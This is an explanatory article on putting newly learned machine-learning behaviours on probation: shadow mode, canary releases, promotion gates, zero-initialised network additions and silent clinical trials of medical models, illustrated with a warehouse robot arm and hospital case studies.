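# Probation for newly learned behaviours: shadow running, limited release and gated updates

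## What it means to put a learned behaviour on probation

A machine-learning system that keeps learning after its release produces new behaviours, such as a retrained model, a new skill or a revised rule for acting. Probation is a period in which a new behaviour has limited or no influence on what the system does while people gather evidence about it. Software companies, hospitals, robotics groups and AI developers all use some form of probation, mostly because tests before release never cover every situation that arises later.

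A robot arm in a parcel warehouse lifts packages out of a pile on a conveyor belt and sets them on mobile robots, which carry them off. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) describes such an arm, which resembles Amazon's Robin machines and grips with eight separately controlled suction cups. Hand-written rules generate possible grips, and a learned model ranks them by their chance of success. Suppose the arm learns a faster grasp, which lifts sooner after the cups touch the package and does well in simulation. Its operator then has to decide when the arm may use it on real packages.

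Mistakes here have ordinary, countable consequences. The arm has to try again if a package stays on the belt, but a person has to fetch one that falls off, and it may block the machine or be damaged. The arm can also lift two packages at once or tear off a label with a badly placed cup, and an operator who counts only missed picks would notice neither.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, often by giving each possible action a probability. The old way of gripping is the *baseline*, the trusted policy now in control, and the faster grasp is the *candidate*. A component's *influence* is how much its output changes what the whole system does, so a candidate whose proposals are only logged has none. A *gate* is the rule for deciding, from evidence, whether the candidate gains influence. *Promotion* is the step that gives the candidate influence, and *rollback*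 returns control to the baseline.

Rolling back a learned behaviour takes more than restoring the old model, because a model depends on the data processing around it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore treats the whole configuration as the thing to restore. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) adds that restoring a robot's old skill brings back its parameters, but the surroundings may have changed since the robot learned it. Rollback also cannot reverse what a robot has already done, such as dropping a package.

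### One formula for many schemes

A single formula covers most forms of probation:

E(a | s) = (1 − λ) · B(a | s) + λ · C(a | s)

Here s is the situation and a is an action. B and C are the probabilities that the baseline and the candidate give to that action, and E is the probability that the system actually takes it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the candidate's influence. At 0 the baseline does everything, and at 1 the candidate has replaced it. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used the same mixture to update a policy in cautious steps, with α where λ stands here. (Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward.)

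The mixture selects one of the two policies instead of blending their actions. With λ at 0.05, the arm uses the new grasp in about five picks out of a hundred and the old one in the rest. Averaging the two grip points would be a mistake because the midpoint may fall in the gap between two packages. Some methods do combine actions. Residual reinforcement learning, for example, adds a learned correction to the baseline's action, so it needs the baseline permanently. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that sum with the mixture, which it uses during training to transfer control from a working baseline to a learning policy.

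The second half of the scheme is the gate, which maps evidence to the next value of λ:

next λ = G(current λ, evidence)

The simplest gate has two outcomes. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a candidate driving policy replaces the current one if a deliberately low estimate of its performance beats the estimate for the current policy; otherwise the current policy stays. The gate for robot skills in *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) has five outcomes: reject, test in isolation, run in shadow, activate, or activate tentatively with a rollback ready. Its decision also depends on operating conditions, so the same version of a skill may pass in a simulator and fail in a space shared with people.

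A timetable is not a gate in this sense. In the method of Bolychev and colleagues, the learning policy gets control more readily when its action looks promising, but a schedule also raises its share. After a finite transition period, λ reaches 1 regardless of the estimates. That may suit training, but a warehouse operator who did the same would be promoting the new grasp on elapsed time alone.

The familiar schemes differ mainly in how they set λ. Shadow mode sets it to 0, so the baseline acts while the candidate receives the real inputs and the system logs the candidate's outputs. One arm cannot carry out two grasps at once, so in *Governed Capability Evolution* Qin and colleagues run the shadow copy in a parallel simulator. In a canary release, λ is the share of cases that the candidate handles from start to finish, such as one package in twenty. The formula as written picks a policy again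 for every action, so one policy could begin a grasp and the other finish it, and the result may be worse than either would manage alone. The mixture in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is closer to a canary release because it works on whole trajectories, meaning complete runs.

Staged autonomy makes λ depend on the kind of situation. The new grasp might have full control for rigid boxes that lie alone and none for soft bags in a heap. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) applies a finer version of this idea to policies learned from past data. The new policy copies the baseline's probability for any action that has few examples in the data for a given situation, but it may change the probabilities of other actions.

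A trust region limits the distance between the two policies directly, instead of using λ. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) made this substitution in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* because they considered mixtures unwieldy in practice. The two methods are closely related because mixing also limits the distance. If distance means total variation, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, the mixture E is exactly λ times as far from the baseline as the candidate is, so its distance from the baseline is at most λ.

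Operators often use several schemes in sequence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a sequence that starts with tests on held-out scenarios and simulators, then moves to shadow mode, then to a limited canary release, and to full use only after a test of monitoring and rollback.

Human review fits the formula less well. In the trial mode of the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an AI agent's output can reach its recipient, but a person reviews every result. The agent's influence then depends on how often the reviewer steps in and whether the review comes before the output has an effect.

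### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

A gate can promote a bad candidate or hold back a good one. In the warehouse, promoting a bad grasp leads to dropped packages, while holding back a good one keeps a slower grasp in use, which makes every pick take slightly longer without setting off an alarm. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, describes the same trade-off in software, where too strict a standard flags good releases as bad and too loose a standard lets bad ones through. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires more or better evidence.

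The two errors rarely do equal harm, so a gate can have different rules for promotion and demotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists conditions that a promotion rule may impose, including a minimum observation period, evidence from diverse sources, stress tests and human approval. Demotion may be faster. The paper also proposes cool-down periods, which keep an agent's authority from repeatedly rising and falling as the evidence fluctuates.

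For ordinary software, a gate can be a test with a fixed input and one correct output. Qin and colleagues point out in *Evolving Skill Modules* that a retrained skill has no such specification. It also comes with no list of what changed. Its gate has to compare results over a limited number of trials, and luck affects those results.

A *confidence bound* is a cautious limit on the true figure that allows for luck. Suppose an operator knows from long use that the old grasp fails on 2.5 percent of picks, and the new grasp fails twice in its first 100 trials. A grasp that really fails 6 percent of the time would do this well in about one in twenty sets of 100 trials, so the operator can be 95 percent confident only that the new grasp's failure rate is below roughly 6 percent. If the observed rate stays at 2 percent, the bound falls to about 2.9 percent after 1,000 trials, which is still worse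 than the old grasp's rate, and to about 2.25 percent after 10,000. A gate that requires the bound to be better than the old grasp's rate would then promote the new grasp.

Some methods let the user decide how cautious to be. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), the user chooses a minimum level of performance and a probability of error, and the algorithm's chance of returning a policy below the minimum is no higher than that probability. The guarantee covers average performance, so a policy can meet the minimum and still badly mishandle a rare kind of package.

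The promise also assumes that future cases resemble the trial cases. *Distribution shift* is a change in a system's inputs between where people test it and where they use it, or between one period and another. Suction cups seal better on flat surfaces, so if the trial month was mostly cardboard boxes and the next month is mostly soft bags, the old failure count is a poor guide to the new one. Results from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, have the same weakness, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* treats them as specific to the environment that produced them.

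A shift in the data can distort the comparison between a candidate model and its baseline. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) concerns models that operators retrain because the data have changed. The trial then takes place while the data are still changing, and the same change may have corrupted the retrained model. A candidate may look better than the baseline this week because of conditions that will not last.

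### Less influence, less information

The less influence a candidate has during its trial, the less the trial shows about its effects. In shadow mode, the operator of the arm collects a log of the grips the candidate proposes. This log can show that the candidate responds in time and seldom proposes a point the arm cannot reach, but not whether a package would have stayed on the cups, because the arm did not use the proposed grip.

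How much this matters depends on whether someone can judge an output without acting on it. *Shadow mode deployments*, a blog post by the engineer nlathia, describes text classifiers in a system that sent automated answers to customers. The team had trained them on old conversations and doubted how well they would do on recent ones, so it ran them in shadow mode and had people check a sample of their decisions. People could judge those decisions by reading the messages, without sending any answers. But shadow mode could not show whether an automated answer would lead customers to solve their own problems. Likewise, almost everything of interest about the grasp can be judged only by carrying it out.

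Each pick also changes the pile from which the next pick starts, so the effects of different choices build up over time. While the baseline acts, the candidate sees only the piles that the baseline leaves behind. Kakade and Langford scored a candidate by how much better its actions are, on average, than the current policy's in the situations that the current policy reaches. If the score is positive, giving the candidate a small enough influence λ improves performance. At λ = 1, improvement is not guaranteed, and performance can fall badly, because the candidate may choose poorly in a few situations that the old policy seldom met and then bring them about often. Good results at low influence are therefore weaker evidence for full influence than they look.

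Once the candidate acts, the cases that provide evidence about it can also cause harm. Out of n cases it handles about λn, and if it causes harm at a rate h per case it handles, the operator should expect λnh harmful outcomes. Suppose a warehouse makes 100,000 picks a day and the candidate has a fault that appears once in 10,000 picks. With λ at 0.01, the candidate makes 1,000 picks a day and the fault takes ten days, on average, to appear, whereas with λ at 1 it appears about ten times on the first day. A low λ gives the staff more time to react, although the candidate must still make about 10,000 picks, on average, before the fault appears. If the staff need a day to notice a failure and roll back, harm during that day accumulates at a hundredth of the full rate when λ is 0.01.

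Some designs get around the problem by allowing a little real action during the shadow phase. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) describes a controller that learns how to intervene in the practice runs another policy learns from. One version of its promotion rule requires a minimum number of observations, a sustained record of predicting better than chance whether an intervention will help, and at least one observation of each of nine possible interventions. To meet the last condition, the system occasionally tries neglected interventions while the controller is still in shadow mode. These trials do little harm in practice runs, but in the warehouse each one would involve a real package.

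### Separate origins, separate names

These practices arose separately and share no standard name. In *Evolving Skill Modules*, Qin and colleagues trace their robot system's versioning and staged promotion to software delivery, and its protective layer around an untrusted component to runtime assurance and safe reinforcement learning.

Sources use different terms for probation and its stages. *Shadow tests*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service AWS, pairs a "shadow variant" with a "production variant". Google's chapter calls the baseline the "live version" or the "control", and uses "traffic teeing" to mean copying live requests to a candidate whose answers nobody receives. Medical researchers use "silent trial" for a similar arrangement, in which a model makes predictions about real patients but the people treating them do not see the predictions. CHAP's successive stages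 are shadow, trial and production. In *Holding a Steady Course* (2026), which deals with agents that store lessons about their own skills, a lesson moves from draft to provisional to confirmed, and the agent cannot see it until it is provisional.

The same term sometimes covers different things. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* separates shadow deployment, where users never receive the candidate's outputs, from canary release, where some of them do. *Governed Capability Evolution* pairs the two in its comparison with software practice, although λ is zero in shadow deployment and positive in canary release. In Google's chapter, a "false positive" is a good release that the gate holds back, but a reader who thinks of promotion as the positive result would take it to mean a bad release that the gate let through.

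## New parts inside a learning system that start with no effect

Probation can also take place inside a learner while it is still training. A neural network passes numbers through many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable *weights*, adds up the products and sends on a result. Training changes the weights to reduce the network's error. Researchers often want to add parts to a working network, such as new units or a correction to its output, without spoiling what it has learned. They commonly do this by giving the new part no influence at first.

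### Why a part with no effect may not learn

Let f be the existing network, x its input and g the new part, which has its own weights θ. Together they produce

y = f(x) + w · g(x; θ)

The number w sets how strongly the new part connects to the output. It resembles the λ of the mixture formula, except that the formula here adds two outputs instead of choosing between two policies. If w starts at 0, y at first equals f(x) exactly for every input, whatever g computes.

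Most networks learn by gradient descent. The training algorithm works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, which is the weight's *gradient*, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If e is the rate at which the error changes with y, then

gradient for θ = e · w · ∂g/∂θ

gradient for w = e · g(x; θ)

At w = 0, the gradient for θ is zero, so g does not learn. The gradient for w is usually not zero, so w changes first and g begins to learn one step later. Suppose f outputs 2, g outputs 0.5 and the right answer is 3. If the error is half the squared difference, e is −1 and the gradient for w is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 0.05. On the next step, θ also has a gradient, scaled by 0.05.

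The new part therefore has no period in which it learns without affecting the system's output. It affects the output after one update and starts to learn on the next, with no gate in between. Training increases the size of w whenever that reduces the error on the current training data.

If g also outputs zero, both gradients are zero and the part never learns. Designers of *adapters*, small trainable additions to a large frozen model, avoid this by setting only one side to zero. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune language models, adds the product of two thin matrices to a matrix of existing weights. One thin matrix starts with random numbers and the other with zeros, so their product is zero but the matrix of zeros still has a gradient. ControlNet, which lets users steer an image generator with outlines or body poses, attaches a trainable copy of part of the generator through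 layers whose weights start at zero.

A new part can also start with no effect and still learn at once. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, studied agents that learn to play Atari games and sometimes stop improving. They suspected a loss of *plasticity*, the ability to learn from new data. Partway through training they froze the last layers of the network, h, and added two identical copies of those layers with fresh random weights, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign:

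y = h(x; θ) + h(x; θ₁) − h(x; θ₂), where θ₁ = θ₂ at the start

The two copies cancel at insertion, so the output does not change. Only θ₁ keeps learning, and its gradient is e · ∂h/∂θ₁, with no factor of w to shrink it. The new part therefore learns at full speed from the first step, but its influence on the output also grows at full speed.

Across 57 games, this raised the overall score by 20 percent compared with other remedies for lost plasticity. It doubled the final score in the game Phoenix, where the score had stalled. It made no difference in Assault, where the agent had stalled because it had not discovered an action that the game newly required. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), however, reports little effect from applying the method to the last layer a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The method also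 failed on simulated robots with a different learning algorithm.

### Replacing units in a working network

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that image classifiers lost plasticity when trained on a long series of two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The networks got up to 88 percent of test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

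Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps replacing the least useful units with new ones. It descends from "generate and test" methods, which create features and keep those that prove useful, a line of work that Dohare and colleagues trace to the Pandemonium program of 1959. The algorithm adds these steps to ordinary training:

1. It updates a utility score for every unit, which is a running average of the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
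2. From time to time it selects the unit with the lowest utility, considering only units older than a *maturity threshold*.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero and resets its age.

Replacement is slow. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one replacement every 200 updates, and the better of the two maturity thresholds tried was 1,000 updates.

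The threshold is necessary because a unit with zero outgoing weights has zero utility, so it would otherwise be the next one removed. *CBPNet* (2025), which adapts the method for small devices, calls this protection a "grace period". It protects the new unit from removal but, unlike probation, does not limit the unit's effect on the network. The outgoing weights can start growing at the next update, while the unit is still immature.

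Even the guarantee at insertion is narrower here than in the formula with w, because the new unit adds nothing but the old unit's contribution is lost. If the old unit had output h and an outgoing weight v, the next layer loses h · v. Replacing the unit with the lowest utility keeps this loss small on average, but not zero.

A robot experiment suggests that such replacements can hurt performance. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) started with a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk to a target, and let its policy keep learning after every step. The task stayed the same for the first 500,000 steps, and then the targets moved. The version with continual backpropagation lost the most performance before the change but was the first to recover after it. Its average success rate after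 the change was 24.6 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the same learner without replacement, although with five runs of each, the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. A version that used layer normalisation instead, a standard rescaling of the values inside a network, reached 43.6 percent. In later tasks where robots handled objects, the researchers had to lower the replacement rate to keep learning stable.

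Part of the early loss may come from a change to the utility score. The units output values between −1 and 1, and the modified score favours units far from those limits because such units can still change. A unit stuck near a limit gets a low score even if the next layer relies on it heavily, so replacing it could remove a large contribution. The experiment does not test this explanation.

### Corrections to a robot's baseline

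The learned correction in residual reinforcement learning can also start at zero. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) set the last layer of the correcting network to zero, so a perfect baseline remains perfect when training begins. The first updates can still push the correction in a bad direction. The correction learns from a *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward each action will bring, and a new critic's estimates are close to random.

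Silver and colleagues therefore held the policy fixed and trained only the critic for a "burn in" period, until the critic's training loss fell below 1.0. This gate tests the critic rather than the correction. The loss measures whether the critic's successive estimates agree with one another and with the rewards received. A low loss is little evidence that the critic is accurate for actions the baseline seldom takes, which are the ones the correction will introduce.

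*What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a separate burn-in unnecessary, and often harmful, with another learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. This algorithm rewards a policy for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. A correction that starts near zero hardly varies, so during burn-in the term for variety became much larger than the task reward, and the critic's estimates collapsed to extreme negative values. Removing the term during burn-in prevented the collapse but brought no gain, because the term returned when normal training began.

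A simpler remedy worked. Ma and colleagues let the baseline act for 20,000 steps, stored the results, and trained the critic and the correction together on the stored and new data. Without the stored data, the robot never learned to insert a peg, the hardest task they tried. Silver and colleagues' algorithm does not reward variety, so these results do not show that the original burn-in was a mistake.

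*Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) uses the same kind of preparation on a physical robot. The baseline first collects about 500 to 600 steps from successful episodes, and an operator takes over when needed. The method also limits the size of the correction throughout training. A limit of 0.3 worked on all three tasks. The researchers report that too low a limit leaves the baseline's faults in place, while too high a limit makes learning unstable.

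Such a limit lasts longer than a zero start, which protects the baseline only until the first update. But limiting the action doesn't limit its consequences. On the warehouse arm, a one-centimetre correction could move a suction cup off the edge of a package.

### Practice before connection

A part can learn without affecting the system's output if its training signal does not have to pass through its connection to that output. *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (Fahlman and Lebiere, 1990) builds whole networks this way. The algorithm first trains direct connections from inputs to outputs until the error stops falling. It then creates a pool of candidate units with different random weights. Each candidate receives the inputs and the outputs of all units installed earlier, but its own output is not connected to the network.

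Meanwhile the rest of the network stays fixed, and each candidate learns to track the error that remains. It does so by maximising

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) |

Here Vₚ is the candidate's value on training example p, Eₚₒ is the network's remaining error at output o on that example, and the bars mark averages. S is large when the candidate's value and the error rise and fall together, or when one rises as the other falls. Either pattern is useful because a later connection with the right sign can cancel some of the error. The formula contains no w, so the candidate has a gradient even though it has no influence.

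When the candidates' scores (S) stop rising, the algorithm installs the highest-scoring candidate, permanently freezes its incoming weights and retrains all connections to the outputs. Fahlman and Lebiere tested the method on 194 points arranged in two interlocking spirals, which a network had to tell apart. All 100 runs succeeded, taking an average of 1,700 passes through the data. Earlier researchers had needed 20,000 passes with standard training on a different network.

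The procedure is a lenient gate. It compares candidates only with one another, so it installs the best one even when all of them are poor, and it scores them on the same examples that trained them. An installed unit is permanent, but retraining the connections offers some protection because it can reduce a useless unit's outgoing weight to almost nothing.

*Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (Konidaris and Barto, 2009) applied a similar delay to whole skills. A skill here is a learned policy for reaching a particular target, unlike the text skills that language-model agents write for themselves. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal, then one that reaches places where the first skill works, and so on back towards the start. Konidaris and Barto tested this in a simulated game where the agent steers a ball around obstacles into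 a hole.

Each new skill had a "gestation period" of 10 episodes, during which the agent could not select it. The skill learned *off-policy*, from experience the agent gathered while following other behaviour. It had its own reward for reaching its target, so it could improve without the agent using it.

The skill became available after a gestation of 10 episodes, however well or badly the agent had learned it. The agent usually chooses the option with the highest estimated value, so Konidaris and Barto gave each new skill an optimistic starting value to encourage its use. They also assumed at first that the skill would work from anywhere, and used its failures to learn where it did not. In one layout of the game, agents that learned skills were clearly ahead of agents without them by episode 50. In a second layout they did slightly worse at first, possibly because they were trying out immature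 skills, and then did much better.

*Option Discovery using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) replaced the fixed 10 episodes with a required number of successful arrivals at the target. The agent uses those successes to make a first estimate of where the skill can start. This is closer to a gate, but the successes come from the agent's general policy, which supplies the new skill's initial weights, rather than from the skill acting by itself. Adding the skill does not change the estimated values of any other skills, but the agent's behaviour can still change at once because the new skill starts with an optimistic value and may outrank the others.

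A chain of skills can also break long after each skill has passed its trial and been admitted. Each skill is trained to reach the region where the next can start, but Slivinski (2020), in *Robust Deep Skill Chaining*, found that these regions drift towards the final goal if the agent keeps updating its estimates of them. One skill may then finish where the next can no longer begin. Slivinski added new skills to bridge such gaps. In a simulated maze, the repaired version did about as well as the earlier method, but results varied too much over 10 runs to show whether the repairs helped.

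### A controller promoted on its predictions

The controller in *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* has to show that it can predict outcomes before it takes over, which tests its judgement in a way that counting episodes or successes does not. It runs while a language model trains on tasks such as operating a computer or querying a database. The model makes several attempts at each task and learns by comparing them, so it learns little when they all succeed or all fail. The controller chooses points at which to branch off extra attempts. It can add 4, 8 or 12 attempts at one of three levels of randomness, which gives nine possible interventions.

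In shadow mode, a hand-written rule makes these choices while the controller predicts how much each one will help. An intervention helps if it moves the share of successful attempts closer to one half, where comparing attempts is most informative, and if this benefit outweighs a small penalty for the extra attempts. The system can measure this after every intervention, so the controller has its own training signal and can learn without influencing the choices.

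The system records each prediction before it sees the outcome, and only then trains the controller on that outcome. Otherwise, the controller could appear skilled by fitting the same cases used to test it. The gate counts a prediction as correct if its sign correctly indicates whether the intervention would help.

For the three promotion conditions, the researchers set the minimum number of observations at 50 branching points and required one trial of each intervention. A sustained record meant that the share of correct signs over the latest 60 branching points stayed above a threshold for 60 branching points in a row. The threshold is

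0.5 + 2 × √(0.25 / 60) ≈ 0.629

This is two standard deviations above the score of one half expected from guessing. With these settings the minimum of 50 has no effect, since a run of 60 already takes longer.

The threshold assumes that helpful and unhelpful interventions are equally common, so that guessing scores one half. This may not hold, since the researchers warn that measured gains can cluster just below zero. If 70 percent of interventions did not help, a controller that always predicted failure would score 0.70 and pass with no skill. It would do little damage afterwards, because a promoted controller normally intervenes only when it predicts a clear gain, but the training would lose the benefit of useful interventions. Comparing the controller with the best constant guess would prevent it from passing this way.

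The main experiments used a simpler rule that kept the controller in shadow for a fixed share of training. An unreliable controller takes over if that share is too short, while too long a share leaves the hand-written rule making choices that the controller could already make better. Under the three conditions, the controller was promoted at step 101 on the operating-system tasks, with 65 percent of recent signs correct, and at step 165 on the database tasks, with 78 percent correct. A single fixed length could not have matched both. These results show that the gate adapts to the task, but not that the language model ends up better trained.

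The design also includes a 200-step limit, which the published account describes inconsistently. In one description, the controller takes over at the limit regardless of skill. In the other, it stays in shadow to the end if it never shows skill. Under the first rule, the gate would delay an unskilled controller but not keep it out. Neither of the two runs reached the limit.

Another experiment compared two controllers after promotion. One kept learning from new outcomes, while the other stopped learning at promotion. The frozen controller's errors were larger and its share of correct signs declined, because the language model kept changing and the same intervention no longer had the same effect. The frozen controller's record from the shadow period was therefore out of date.

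## Running a whole model beside the one in charge

That controller ran in shadow mode inside a training process. Hospitals and software companies do the same with whole models.

### The procedure

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe software that runs prediction models on live medical records at Stanford Health Care. With Stanford as the example, a shadow run goes like this:

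1. An event starts the run, such as a doctor's click to order a blood test.
2. The system sends a copy of the input to the candidate. At Stanford, it fetches the patient's data from the live record at that moment, because the candidate would have nothing else to go on in real use.
3. The baseline acts, and the people making decisions do not see the candidate's output.
4. The system logs that output with the time, the input and a code for the patient.
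5. Once the outcome exists, a second program looks it up and joins it to the logged output.
6. The operator compares the candidate's errors with the baseline's.

Matching predictions to outcomes can take a long time. If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, nobody can fully score it for a month. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* notes that ethical concerns or a lack of resources can also make the true answer impossible to obtain. The predictions have to stay hidden in the meantime, because a clinician who sees or learns from them may change the outcomes later used to score the model.

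If both models give yes-or-no answers, an operator who pays experts to judge cases can compare the models by sending the experts only the cases where they disagree. Suppose the models run side by side on 1,000 cases and agree on 940. They are both right or both wrong on each of those, so any difference in their error counts comes from the other 60. If the candidate is right in 40 of the 60, it makes 20 fewer errors than the baseline across all 1,000 cases. Each model's total error rate remains unknown, because the experts haven't checked the cases where the models agree.

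Some faults show up before any outcomes are known. Empty fields in the log point to a broken data feed, and time stamps show whether the candidate produces predictions soon enough. A change in the mix of inputs is a sign of drift. A live run can also expose flaws in the design of an earlier test. Corbin and colleagues give the example of researchers excluding patients from a test using information unavailable at the time of prediction.

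Hospitals often have no earlier model to use as a baseline, because the doctors decide unaided. Researchers then usually compare the model's score in the silent trial with its score on older data. A lower score in the trial suggests that the earlier test overestimated the model's performance, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model would do better than the doctors.

### A kidney model and a change of file format

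Many silent trials measure a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The model gives each case a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a case is flagged as positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The curve plots this trade-off for every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a model that guesses at random has 0.5.

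*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones have a blockage that will need surgery. The researchers had 1,643 scans from 294 patients, and the model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of them.

The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated their patients as usual while a separate team recorded the predictions. The AUROC was 0.50 on 523 new scans from 150 patients. Sensitivity was 100 percent and specificity was zero, which means the model flagged every kidney as blocked. The confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.50, so the model was probably giving nearly every image the same score.

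Kwong and colleagues suspected several changes in the data. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average instead of 61), more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.84 for the model that used images alone, and to 0.85 for the model that also used age and side. The file format therefore explains nearly all of the failure, although the paper's abstract lists it beside age and side as if the three were comparable.

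The team had found this repair by experimenting on data from the first silent trial, so they could no longer use those data to test it fairly. They retrained the model on the old and new scans and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.92 with images alone and 0.91 with age and side added.

Even so, the second trial's results do not show that the model is ready to decide on surgery. The image-only version caught 99 percent of the blocked kidneys but correctly cleared only 52 percent of the others. Since only 75 of the 711 scans showed a blocked kidney, about four in five of the model's alarms were false. AUROC does not reveal this, because it measures how well a model ranks cases, regardless of how rare the condition is.

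### Smaller drops in other hospitals

At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 models from 11 January to 15 February 2023. When a doctor ordered a common blood test, each model predicted whether one part of the result would be abnormal. The researchers had trained the models on orders from 2015 to 2021. The AUROC of every model was lower in the silent trial than on the older data, by 0.01 to 0.08. The sodium model fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The calcium model's drop, from 0.80 to 0.79, could be chance. A drop in all 12 is less likely to be chance, although the models shared data feeds and so may have shared a fault.

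Corbin and colleagues offer several possible causes. Patients and medical practice may have changed, and the translation between the research database and the live record was imperfect. Some data that seem available in the research database may also be missing from the live record when the model runs. They recommend that hospitals base the final decision to deploy a model on its silent score. The computing for their trial cost less than $300.

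A hospital can work out how much of a drop comes from each kind of cause. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) compares a model's score on old data with its live score a year later, and adds a third measurement. The researchers used the old research pipeline to extract data for the new period as well. The drop then splits into two parts:

total drop = (old period, research pipeline − new period, research pipeline) + (new period, research pipeline − new period, live pipeline)

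The first bracket measures change over time with the pipeline held fixed, and the second measures differences between the pipelines over the same period. The distinction matters because retraining on recent cases may help with change over time, but a fault like Toronto's file format needs an engineer.

Newer kinds of model show the same pattern. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a group of language-model agents that read cancer patients' notes for six side effects of immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart. The agents also extract how severe each side effect is, whether the doctor blames the treatment and how certain the doctor is. On 263 older notes, the system detected current side effects with an F1 of 0.92. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the system finds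 most real cases and raises few false alarms.

From May to July 2025, the system silently processed 884 new notes. F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. These figures pool the judgements of severity, cause and certainty, so they are not exactly comparable with the 0.92. On the older notes, though, each of those judgements had scored 0.92 or 0.93 for current side effects. The system's severity grades matched a human reviewer's in 62 percent of the new notes. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to new record templates, a wider range of cases and different writing habits.

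They then ran a randomised experiment with 17 people to test whether the system helps the staff who extract such data by hand. The system's suggestions cut the median time per note by 43.5 percent. But the 20 notes came from the older collection, where the system had scored higher, so the experiment does not show how much it would help at the accuracy it had in the silent trial.

Good predictions may also be of little use. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, spent 13 months silently predicting which outpatients at the University Hospital of Zurich would miss an MRI appointment. The AUROC fell from 0.65 on older data to 0.61 on 5,882 new appointments, partly because the inputs had changed. A missing reason for the appointment had been one of the model's strongest predictors, but the share of appointments with no reason recorded fell from about 14 percent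 to 5 or 6 percent.

The silent trial tested the whole process, from extracting the data to sending predictions to staff, but it could not show whether acting on the predictions would help. When staff later phoned a random selection of high-risk patients, 21.9 percent missed their appointments, compared with 22.0 percent of those who got no call. Only 158 of the 274 patients answered the phone. Measuring such effects takes randomised trials like this one, or methods that estimate the results of actions not taken, which *AI as an intervention* recommends using alongside silent trials.

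No formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026) searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria. The great majority reported technical scores such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against the clinical facts at the site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate, silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months.

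A hospital told that a model has passed a silent trial therefore needs to ask what the trial measured and how long it ran. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says that some trials used measures with no clinical value. Her co-author Melissa McCradden, who leads Project CANAIRI, a collaboration developing guidance, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

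### Replaying past conversations

A developer can also run a shadow test on stored inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI uses to test a new language model on conversations that people had with an older one.

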